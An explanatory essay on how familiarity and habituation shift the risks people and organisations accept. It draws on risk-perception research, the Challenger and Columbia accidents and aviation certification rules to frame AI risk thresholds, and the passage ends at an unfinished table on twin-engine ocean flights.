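# How familiarity with AI changes which risks people accept

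## What acceptable risk means and how experience changes it

Acceptable risk is the level of possible harm that a person, an organisation or a regulator will tolerate in return for a benefit. Engineers and psychologists began to study it systematically in the late 1960s, with nuclear power, cars and aircraft in mind, and the same questions now arise about artificial intelligence. The level people tolerate usually changes over time. People who resisted a technology when it was new often come to accept it, and the organisations that run it relax rules they once thought essential. Sometimes this is justified, because years of use have shown the technology to be safer than anyone could have known at the start. In other cases people have become used to the danger even though it is as great as before.

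Users, armed forces and AI developers have all set limits on AI systems that were unfamiliar to them a few years ago, and have since had time to get used to those systems. To judge whether a limit moved for a good reason, one must first distinguish the different meanings of "acceptable".

The dominant definition of safety in industry, according to Fearnley and Habli's *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, where risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Engineers usually can't reduce risk to zero, so someone has to decide how much is tolerable. Fearnley and Habli stress that no universal standard exists for this. The tolerable level varies with the industry and the application, and it depends partly on value judgments, so two engineers can agree on the likelihood and severity of each harm a system might cause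 and still disagree about whether it is safe.

### Measured, perceived and tolerated risk

People often use the word "risk" for three different quantities without separating them. The measured risk is a rate of harm in records or tests, such as deaths per million flights. The perceived risk is how dangerous the activity seems to a particular person. The tolerated level is the point beyond which that person wants something done. In AI policy, a threshold is a tolerated level that someone has written down, at which the people in charge must stop a system, withhold it or give it stronger safeguards.

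Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, use a simple model that helps here. A person's readiness to take a risk equals the perceived benefit minus the perceived risk, with the perceived risk multiplied by a weight *b*:

readiness = perceived benefit − *b* × perceived risk

The weight *b* is how heavily the person counts danger against gain. Measured risk is not in the formula, so it can affect behaviour only by changing what people perceive. Someone may become more willing to use a technology because the benefit looks larger, because the danger looks smaller, or because *b* has shrunk and the same danger counts for less. An outsider who sees only that use has gone up cannot tell which of these happened.

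### Reading tolerance from behaviour, or asking about it

Chauncey Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to infer from people's behaviour how much risk they tolerate. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he assumed that a society arrives by trial and error at a roughly acceptable balance of risk and benefit, so accident statistics reveal how much risk people accept. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the estimated monetary value of the benefit for activities such as driving, flying and hunting. People seemed to accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they chose than from those imposed on them. The accepted risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

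Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, a commentary on Starr's relationships, wrote that what a society will accept can be found either by analysing recorded statistics, as Starr did, or by surveying people. The trouble with statistics is that people live with many things they never agreed to. A worker who breathes asbestos dust has not accepted the hazard if nobody told him what the dust does. The problem is worse for studying how standards change, because if whatever people live with counts as acceptable, then every decline in standards counts as acceptable once it has happened, and nobody could ever find that a society had grown careless.

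For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues surveyed members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Some participants rated the benefits of 30 activities and technologies, such as vaccinations, bicycles, handguns and nuclear power, while others rated the risk of dying from them. Everyone then judged whether the present risk of each item was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it would have to change to become acceptable. Dividing the perceived risk by that factor gives an acceptable level. When Fox-Glassman and Weber later repeated the exercise, those who rated risk gave motor vehicles a score of 50 and wanted them 7.9 times safer, which puts the acceptable score at about 6.3.

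In the 1978 study, participants judged half the time that the item should be safer, and only 40% of the time that its risk was acceptable as it stood. So half the time they rejected risk levels that Starr's method would have treated as accepted. The study still found the link Starr had proposed between benefit and tolerance, but it was weak. The correlation between perceived benefit and acceptable risk was 0.42 among people who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits.

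Participants also rated each item on nine scales, such as how new the risk was, how well science understood it, and whether people could think about it calmly. The answers fell into two clusters, which Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues called "dread risk" and "unknown risk". Dread risk covers harms that seem catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level, and unknown risk covers harms that are new, delayed or poorly understood. Slovic's later work found much the same clusters, which help explain why nuclear power can feel more dangerous than cars, even though cars kill and injure far more people.

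Familiarity should make a risk seem less unknown. It is less clear whether it also reduces dread, and the repeat study is about the best evidence available. In August 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber asked 75 Americans, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, about the same 30 items. On a scale from 1 (new) to 7 (old), the average rating rose from 4.41 in 1978 to 5.33. Participants also thought that the people exposed to these risks now understood them much better. Average dread was almost unchanged, at 2.85 in 1978 and 2.84 in 2013. Yet the share of "should be safer" judgments fell from 50% to 25.8%, and the share of "acceptable" ones rose from 40% to 66.4%.

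Fox-Glassman and Weber think this change over 35 years is more likely to have happened because many of the risks fell than because people got used to them. Firearm deaths in the United States, for example, dropped from 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011. Their other example, smoking, supports that explanation less well. Far fewer Americans smoked in 2011 than in 1978, but by their account the risk of death among smokers rose over the decades. Fox-Glassman and Weber also allow that the standard for acceptable risk may have changed, but they point out that the 1978 group was liberal and environmentally minded, and may have been stricter to begin with. Without an item-by-item comparison between the fall in measured risk and the fall in complaints, the cause remains uncertain.

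People can consider something very risky without wanting the risk reduced. In 1978, people wanted the largest reductions for the items they thought most dangerous, but by 2013 that relationship was no longer statistically significant. Handguns had the highest perceived risk on the list, at 77, yet participants on average wanted almost no change. The results for smoking were similar.

Research on AI does not yet have data covering a comparable number of years. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Risk Preference and Risk Perception When Adopting High-Risk and Low-Risk AI*, surveyed 406 people about self-driving cars and recommendation algorithms and found that they were generally cautious. The survey provides a baseline, but researchers would have to ask the same questions again to detect change.

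### Habituation

Habituation means responding less to a signal or hazard after meeting it repeatedly without harm. It is among the simplest forms of learning, and even sea slugs show it. The response usually recovers after a rest. It also tends to return when the signal changes, which is how experimenters distinguish habituation from tiredness.

People pay less attention to computer security warnings as they see them repeatedly. Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at such warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, 2015). Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with further showings. In a follow-up, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues tracked participants over a five-day working week. Attention declined across the week,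 though it partly recovered between days. Over three weeks of installing apps on their phones, people in another experiment by the team heeded permission warnings less and less. Warnings that changed their appearance lost less of their effect.

The participants got no new evidence during those three weeks that the apps were safe. Their response to the warnings weakened even though the risk, and possibly their opinion of it, had not changed. A survey of beliefs can miss habituation entirely, because a person who clicks through a warning may still be able to explain what it means.

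The comparison between a phone user and an organisation is partly an analogy, because standards at a company or a space agency slip through meetings, paperwork and deadlines rather than through changes in a visual cortex. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the organisational process normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to treat a breach of its own safety standard as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. Researchers use "automation complacency" for the poorer monitoring of an automated system by people who have found it reliable, and "domestication" for the process in which people fit a new technology into daily routines until they take it for granted. All of these involve repetition without harm, but they differ in who gets used to it.

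### Rare failures and small samples

Even people who pay constant attention to a risk they live with have trouble learning about it from experience, because their own experience is usually too small a sample to include the harm they should worry about.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa a series of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read the odds. The other half could press two buttons on a screen as often as they liked to see what each paid, before making one choice that counted. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned by pressing the buttons.

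Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction one would expect if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight. The students pressed the two buttons a median of 15 times in total per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its true probability would predict. Such results are common in small samples. Hertwig and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a source where the event has a 10% chance. The event turns up twice on average, but 392 of the 1,000 people will see it once or never, while 323 will see it more than twice, so more people will underestimate the risk than overestimate it.

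The result has held up. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found a robust difference between reading about odds and sampling them, though its size depended on the structure of the gamble. Small samples were the largest cause. Researchers still disagree about whether anything else contributes. Wulff and colleagues found that a gap persisted after they had nearly eliminated sampling error, and saw signs that people weight probabilities differently in the two situations. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, controlled for sampling bias and found the pattern reversed. Most questions about technology don't depend on settling this disagreement, because the sampling problem alone is enough to make many users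 too optimistic.

If a tool fails once in every 1,000 uses, and each use is independent of the others, one person has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of getting through 500 uses without a failure. Among 1,000 such people, roughly 606 will never have seen the tool fail, 304 will have seen one failure, and 90 will have seen two or more. Their combined records will show around 500 failures, even though most of them could truthfully report that the tool has never failed when they used it.

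A user's experience with a tool is evidence of how often it fails. If the tool failed once in 100 uses, a clean run of 500 would happen less than 1% of the time, so anyone who has had such a run can reasonably dismiss a failure rate that high. According to a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, *n* trials without a failure exclude, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

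Five hundred clean uses therefore rule out rates above 3/500, or 1 in 167, which is six times the true rate in the example. Ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean uses, and ruling out rates above 1 in a million takes about 3 million. The rule also assumes independent trials and a constant rate. Updating the tool or using it for harder jobs weakens the case for counting the earlier uses at all.

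### Near misses

A record with no failures may also include near misses, in which chance helped avert disaster. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, studied what people learn from such events. Participants, including students and NASA employees and contractors, rated a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure.

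In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt that the situation was less risky, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. These results do not fit well with an explanation Dillon and Tinsley considered, that participants had learned from the system's survival that it might be tougher than they thought.

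Pilots also treated close calls much like safe outcomes in a study that Stephen Walmsley described to PsyPost for *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*. He and a colleague had 142 pilots read fictional accounts of pilots without an instrument rating flying into questionable weather. Walmsley noted that a close call may have taken much more luck than a safe outcome.

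Both experiments used written scenarios, in which nobody's job or life was at stake, but they suggest that how an event is described matters in practice. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) reprints part of an abstract by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people underestimate later danger when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. An organisation describes its close calls this way when it records them as "no harm done". The researchers found that the effect reverses when people see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened.

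### When people become stricter

Experience can also make people's standards stricter. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people a long series of dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. When the experimenters cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 6%, participants began calling some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Participants who judged photographs of faces began to see neutral expressions as threatening once threatening ones became rare. The shift appeared even when the experimenters warned participants about it and paid them to resist it.

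If that carries over to technology, people may complain more about safety as the world gets safer, because they widen their idea of a threat as clear examples run out. Fearnley and Habli describe a seemingly similar change in AI, where "safety" has expanded from physical harm and property damage to include mental wellbeing, systemic injustice and human extinction. But they attribute the change largely to the technology's new abilities, which can cause harms that older machines could not, rather than to a shortage of the older kinds of accident.

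Rarity can also have the opposite effect. People watching short dashcam clips for hazards missed them at more than twice the rate when 4% of clips contained one as when half did. In *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues traced the conflicting findings to feedback. As targets became rare, participants who were told after each answer whether they were right became less willing to call a doubtful item a target, while those who got no feedback became more willing. Everyday use of a mostly reliable tool is probably closer to the feedback condition, since each uneventful use is a small confirmation that the tool was safe to use. But the study used a dot-sorting task, which is weak evidence for any claim about society at large.

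### Three explanations for a looser threshold

A person or organisation may loosen a threshold because measurements showed that the risk was lower than people had feared. The change is an evidence-based relaxation if those measurements meet a standard that the organisation set beforehand. The standard has to come first because almost any clean record will look sufficient to people who choose the pass mark after seeing the result. The rule of three gives a rough check on whether the record is long enough to support the claim.

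The rival explanation for accepting more risk is habituation, in a broad sense. People have met the hazard many times without harm, and dulled attention, small samples and lucky escapes have made it feel ordinary. The limit of acceptable risk then drifts, meaning that it moves without evidence that the risk has fallen. Drift tends to be gradual, and those responsible may not notice that they have decided anything.

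Decision-makers may also see the danger as clearly as ever but relax a safeguard because it is expensive, a deadline is close or a rival has gone ahead without one. This too is drift if nobody has shown the risk to be lower, but the change should follow a budget or a competitor's launch more closely than a run of months without incidents. In practice the explanations overlap, because an organisation under pressure will look harder for reassuring evidence, and people who have grown used to a hazard will find that evidence easier to believe. The most useful clue is often whether the risk was measured before or after the decision to loosen the limit.

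## The Space Shuttle: how repeated damage came to be accepted

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters, which the company Morton Thiokol made for NASA, the US space agency. Rubber seals in the boosters' joints had come back damaged from earlier flights, and people at both organisations knew it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, led by former secretary of state William Rogers, used memos, test reports and testimony to assemble an unusually full record of how a standard that allowed no damage had loosened.

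### From no erosion to acceptable erosion

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, with putty in front to shield them from heat. The secondary ring was a backup in case the primary ring failed. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, so any erosion meant the joint was not working as designed.

Doubts about the joint began before the Shuttle flew. In a 1977 test, engineers filled a booster case with water under pressure and found that the joint opened slightly, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close. Thiokol did not expect this to cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He also wrote two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed and sent in 1978 and 1979,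 but the Commission found no reply to either.

O-ring erosion first appeared on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. Gas had eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion ever found on a primary O-ring between segments of a recovered booster. Nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next launch, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

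In 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint opened under pressure. They reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning a single failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA's rules required a backup for such systems, so headquarters waived the rule in March 1983, less than a week before a launch. Two officials told the Commission that NASA approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, but the man who signed it denied any connection between the two. Several managers still believed the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases.

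After the tenth flight, in February 1984, engineers found erosion on two primary rings. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA approved the next flight on that basis. The design had allowed no erosion, but the programme now permitted some, with a margin of about 5%. The measurements were real, but they were made after the damage and did not show that the joint had become any safer.

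The joint was getting worse. To check that the rings were in place, technicians blew air into the joint, and from early 1984 they used higher pressure. The higher pressure improved the test, but it also blew holes in the putty that let hot gas through to the rings. In the joints at the boosters' nozzles, the share of flights with erosion or escaping gas rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the test pressure went up. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol said they had known the test could contribute to the erosion.

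In January 1985 a Shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), colder than on any earlier flight. Gas leaked past primary rings between segments on both boosters, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made the leaks more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way, but it called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". By the time the analysis reached the top-level review, it had been cut from 18 pages to a one-page chart that left out temperature.

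A flight that April then showed that the model behind the limit was wrong. A primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the secondary ring behind it had eroded too. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a "launch constraint", which was supposed to hold until someone had fixed the problem or shown that it would not recur. He then waived it for six launches in a row. His technical argument was that the air test on that joint had been too weak to reveal a bad seal and that a stronger test would catch the next one. But he also told the Commission that the question in the reviews was whether new damage was "within our experience base". Managers were now comparing new damage with earlier damage instead of with the original design.

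Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his management in July 1985 that the same failure between segments could kill a crew. Thiokol set up a task force to find a fix. In December, before the fix was finished, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in the tracking system. When Rogers asked the Thiokol manager Brian Russell why he had proposed this, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." An entry dated 23 January 1986 recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy later said the entry was a mistake.

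### The night before the launch

On 27 January, the forecast for the next morning was below freezing. Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by teleconference not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F. They took this figure from the coldest previous flight, when so much gas had got past the seals. Even the most cautious people in the discussion based their proposed limit on what the Shuttle had already survived.

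The engineers also had trouble proving their case. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and another participant pointed out that gas had also escaped on a flight at 75°F. The managers compared only the flights with damage, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. The Commission later added the undamaged flights. Only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damage in the joints between segments, while all four at 63°F or below did. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven damaged flights included the four coldest.

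George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but said he would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. According to Boisjoly's testimony to the Commission, Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching.

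Lund later said that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", but nobody could prove that the seals would fail. *Challenger* lifted off the next morning with the joints at about 31°F (−1°C). Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the officials above Marshall in the chain of launch decisions, had not heard about the objection.

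### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

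The flight record could not show whose estimate was right. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss rule out only loss rates above about 12%. The chance of completing 24 flights safely was 79% at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 (0.99^24) and above 99.9% at the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. The clean record was therefore almost as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. To rule out rates above 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

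The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of other solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". The Shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two vehicles, or about one in every 68 missions.

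Officials also misread the evidence from the damaged rings. Erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in tests, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the seal to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. A safety factor is spare strength for unforeseen loads or flaws, so a beam that cracks in ordinary use has none. The officials had treated a near miss as a success, as participants did in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments.

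### Vaughan's explanation

Feynman likened NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next is safe. Diane Vaughan rejected the comparison in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the book that made "normalization of deviance" widely known. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reprints a passage in which she wrote that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because people were convinced by their own analysis and the success of later missions that it was safe to fly.

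In Vaughan's account, the change began among the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters. Each time they found damage, they analysed it, decided it was tolerable, and flew again. They then judged the next case against the damage they had already accepted. Tight schedules and budgets made it routine to trade some safety for time or money. Vaughan calls the third element "structural secrecy", meaning that layers of hierarchy and the division of work keep information from people who could act on it. Aldrich gave the Commission an example. Once the booster managers stopped classifying erosion as an anomaly, they stopped logging it, so the anomaly reports that should have reached his office were never written.

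Vaughan also argues that the people involved were following their organisation's rules. Much of the record supports this. NASA had procedures for waivers and flight reviews, and managers used them to approve one flight after another. Mulloy maintained that launching in the cold violated no launch rule and needed no waiver. But NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and it did not. The 1983 waiver bypassed the board that should have handled it, although board representatives signed it. People at NASA seem to have followed the procedures for accepting a risk more closely than those for reporting it to their superiors.

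The rival explanation is that managers knew of the danger and chose to go ahead anyway. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which applies Vaughan's theory to AI companies, calls this the "amoral calculator" model. The Commission leaned towards it in one finding, that Thiokol's management reversed its position, against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the Commission concluded that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Only the claim that they had known conflicts with Vaughan's account.

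Vaughan's account is the more convincing one for the years from 1981 to 1985. The official who signed the 1983 waiver said that people in the programme considered the boosters one of their least worrying components. Boisjoly himself had been comfortable with flying eroded seals in normal conditions. Losing a Shuttle would also have hurt NASA far more than a delay, so even cynical managers would have taken the gamble only if they sincerely thought a loss very unlikely. Vaughan explains how they came to think so. Her theory fits the evening before the Challenger launch less well. Thiokol's managers had heard a specific warning from their own engineers. Years of habituation had made the risk look small, but pressure led them to change their recommendation, within about half an hour of hearing their customer's displeasure and with no new flight data.

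Feynman found that the people who checked the Shuttle's flight software had kept their standards, while standards in other parts of NASA had slipped under pressure. A separate group tested each new version as a sceptical customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as serious. These standards held even though management had recently suggested cutting the expensive tests as unnecessary so late in the Shuttle's history. This is only one comparison, and software errors may be easier to catch than worn rubber. Still, it counts against the idea that an organisation under production pressure will inevitably lower its standards.

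### Columbia

NASA redesigned the booster joint after *Challenger*, and O-rings never destroyed another Shuttle. But on 1 February 2003, the Shuttle *Columbia* broke up during re-entry because a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had punched a hole in its wing during launch. Drawing on the official investigation, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) report in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* that foam had come loose on at least 30 earlier missions. NASA at first classified the loss of foam as an in-flight anomaly, but downgraded it to an "action item" just months before the accident.

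The repair to the joint had lasted, but NASA was again treating familiar damage as less serious because it was familiar. Dillon, Tinsley and two colleagues found that before each of the two accidents, staff reported fewer anomalies as missions accumulated. They thought staff had probably stopped seeing some problems as anomalies. But successful repairs would also reduce the number of reports, and the totals alone can't separate the two explanations.

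The investigation's support for Vaughan's theory is not fully independent because, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she wrote most of the *Columbia* report's chapter tracing the accident to NASA's history. But the 30 missions and the downgrade are facts about the programme that don't depend on her interpretation.

### Relaxed rules that did not end in disaster

Investigators study organisations that have had accidents, not those that relaxed a rule and went decades without one. In a collection of disasters, every relaxed rule will therefore look like a step towards an accident. Barkett and colleagues accept that their three cases, which include *Challenger*, show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

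The Shuttle's main engines are a less famous case. NASA originally certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run twice as long without failing. US aviation regulators count a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, leaving no margin. Its officials then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure. Feynman saw the same decline here as in the boosters, but he conceded that the argument about the blades might be right. All three engines worked perfectly on *Challenger*'s last flight. If the O-rings had also held, few people outside NASA would know that anyone had relaxed the rule on erosion.

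Research on other industries has not filled this gap. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 and kept 33 works on safety in high-risk industries, including 14 on healthcare and others on oil and gas, railways, aviation and firefighting. The sectors shared similar themes, above all production pressure, which featured in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. In one example, clinicians disconnected monitors before a patient had fully woken from anaesthesia, to free the operating room sooner. People losing their sense of the risk is central to Vaughan's theory, but only three of the healthcare papers discussed it, compared with eight of the nine on the energy and process industries.

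Most of the works offered no new data. By the review's count, 21 relied on secondary data, and seven of the rest were case studies. One person coded all the texts, and the reviewers did not grade the quality of the studies because they considered the usual tools unsuited to conceptual papers. The reviewers searched for works that used phrases such as "normalization of deviance" or "risk normalization", so they could find industries where researchers had applied the idea, but not industries where researchers had looked for the process and failed to find it. One of the works, on the oil and gas industry, states that such shortcuts rarely lead to serious safety problems. To learn how dangerous drift usually is, someone would have to track a set of rules from the day each was relaxed, including those that never caused an accident.

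## Aircraft: autopilots, twin-engine ocean flights and the two-pilot rule

Commercial aviation includes some of the cases that collections of disasters leave out. Since the 1950s, regulators have relaxed several aviation rules, usually in writing and often with figures, and have kept counting failures afterwards. Pilots also have longer experience than almost anyone else of supervising a machine that does part of their job.

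### Autopilots and automatic landing

Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an autopilot in Paris in 1914, holding his hands in the air as he flew past the judges. Wiley Post used one in 1933 on the first solo flight around the world. These early devices held an aircraft level and on course. If one failed at cruising altitude, the pilot usually had time to switch it off and take over.

Automatic landing in fog was harder to accept, because a fault just above the runway leaves the pilot almost no time to react. British engineers worked on it from 1945, and in June 1965 a Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown on a scheduled passenger flight. The British authorities had required automatic landing to be ten times safer than ordinary landing, which ended in a fatal accident about once in a million landings. Crews used the system in clear weather first and gained permission to land in thicker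 fog by stages. During those years they got used to the system, but they also built up a record of how it performed.

### One in a billion

Regulators came to apply similar reasoning to every system on an airliner. For years, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had mainly considered whether a single fault could bring an aircraft down. In 1970 it extended the rule to combinations of faults, because aircraft systems had become more complex and more critical. Failures that would prevent a safe landing had to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982) defined that phrase as a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less for each hour of flight.

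The figure of one accident in a billion hours comes from accident records and some round numbers. The training company Sassofia (2024) starts from about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about 10% of them caused by failures in the aircraft's systems. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together may cause one accident in ten million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last step, which relies on the assumption that a large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident. Each failure therefore gets a hundredth of the allowance, or one accident in a billion hours. Vertical's *Understanding Aircraft System Safety Assessments* starts instead from four accidents per million hours in the 1970s and presents the target as a deliberate improvement on that record.

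No manufacturer could prove by flying that it meets this limit. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is no higher than one in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

Engineers calculate the probability instead. They list the ways each system can fail and grade the consequences. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) limits "major" failures, which significantly reduce safety margins and may injure people, to about one in 100,000 flight hours. It limits "hazardous" failures, which may kill a small number of people, to about one in ten million. The one-in-a-billion limit applies to "catastrophic" failures, which cause multiple deaths. Engineers then draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of broken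 parts that could cause it, and multiply the probabilities within each combination.

In one of the FAA's examples, a part has a 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of failing during a 2.5-hour flight. A second part fails four times in a million hours, but it can stay broken unnoticed for 1,000 hours, so there is a 0.4% chance that it has already failed. Multiplying these probabilities gives one in a billion per flight, which is within the limit. The design is still unacceptable, because the FAA also limits the chance of such a hidden fault to 1 in 1,000. With rare exceptions, the FAA forbids designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic. It also will not accept a calculation alone if experience shows that the failure can happen.

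Engineers derived the limits for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The FAA has kept them since the 1970s because aircraft designed this way have remained acceptably safe in service. The calculations are easier to skew than the limits, because someone has to judge how serious each failure would be.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had added MCAS to offset the effect of larger engines on the aircraft's handling. Barkett and colleagues recount that Boeing, competing with a new Airbus, modified the 737 because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and would spare airlines costly simulator training. MCAS was at first a minor system for rare situations,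 but during development Boeing expanded its authority and made it rely on a single sensor.

Boeing's engineers graded an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". It was therefore allowed to occur about once in 100,000 hours instead of once in a billion, and the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply. The engineers assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter the problem. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that this assumption was wrong, although it was consistent with industry guidelines. The crew faced several warnings at once, and MCAS kept reactivating after they corrected it.

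The FAA was responsible for catching such mistakes, but Boeing employees acting as its authorised representatives did much of the safety analysis. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns about the certification. Barkett and colleagues argue that decades of mostly successful collaboration had led the FAA to trust Boeing instead of checking its work independently. If so, the FAA had grown used to Boeing much as people grow used to a machine. Boeing's commercial motives probably explain at least as much as this trust does. Delegation alone did not create the error, since a government engineer who followed the same guidelines might have accepted the same grade, but it did leave fewer reviewers with no stake in the result.

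After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. By the FAA's own definition, nobody should expect a catastrophic failure even once in the lifetime of all aircraft of a type. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash happened before Boeing had finished. Congress tightened the certification law in 2020. In response, the FAA's 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting failures and the time pilots would take to respond to them, but keeps the one-in-a-billion figure.

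### Twin-engine flights far from an airport

Engines fail often enough for regulators to count the failures, so there is a much more direct test of whether relaxing the rules for twin-engine aircraft was justified. A twin-engine aircraft that loses one engine must reach an airport on the other, so regulators limit how far away that airport may be, measured in minutes of flight on one engine in still air.

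The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces the US rule to 1936, when operators had to show that there were landing fields at 100-mile intervals along a route. A 60-minute limit followed in 1953. Jet engines later proved much more reliable, and airlines pressed the FAA to let twin-engine aircraft fly more direct routes across oceans. The resulting programme is called ETOPS, now short for "extended operations". The main steps appear in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) and the accompanying regulations.

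| Year | Maximum time from an airport | Engine shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
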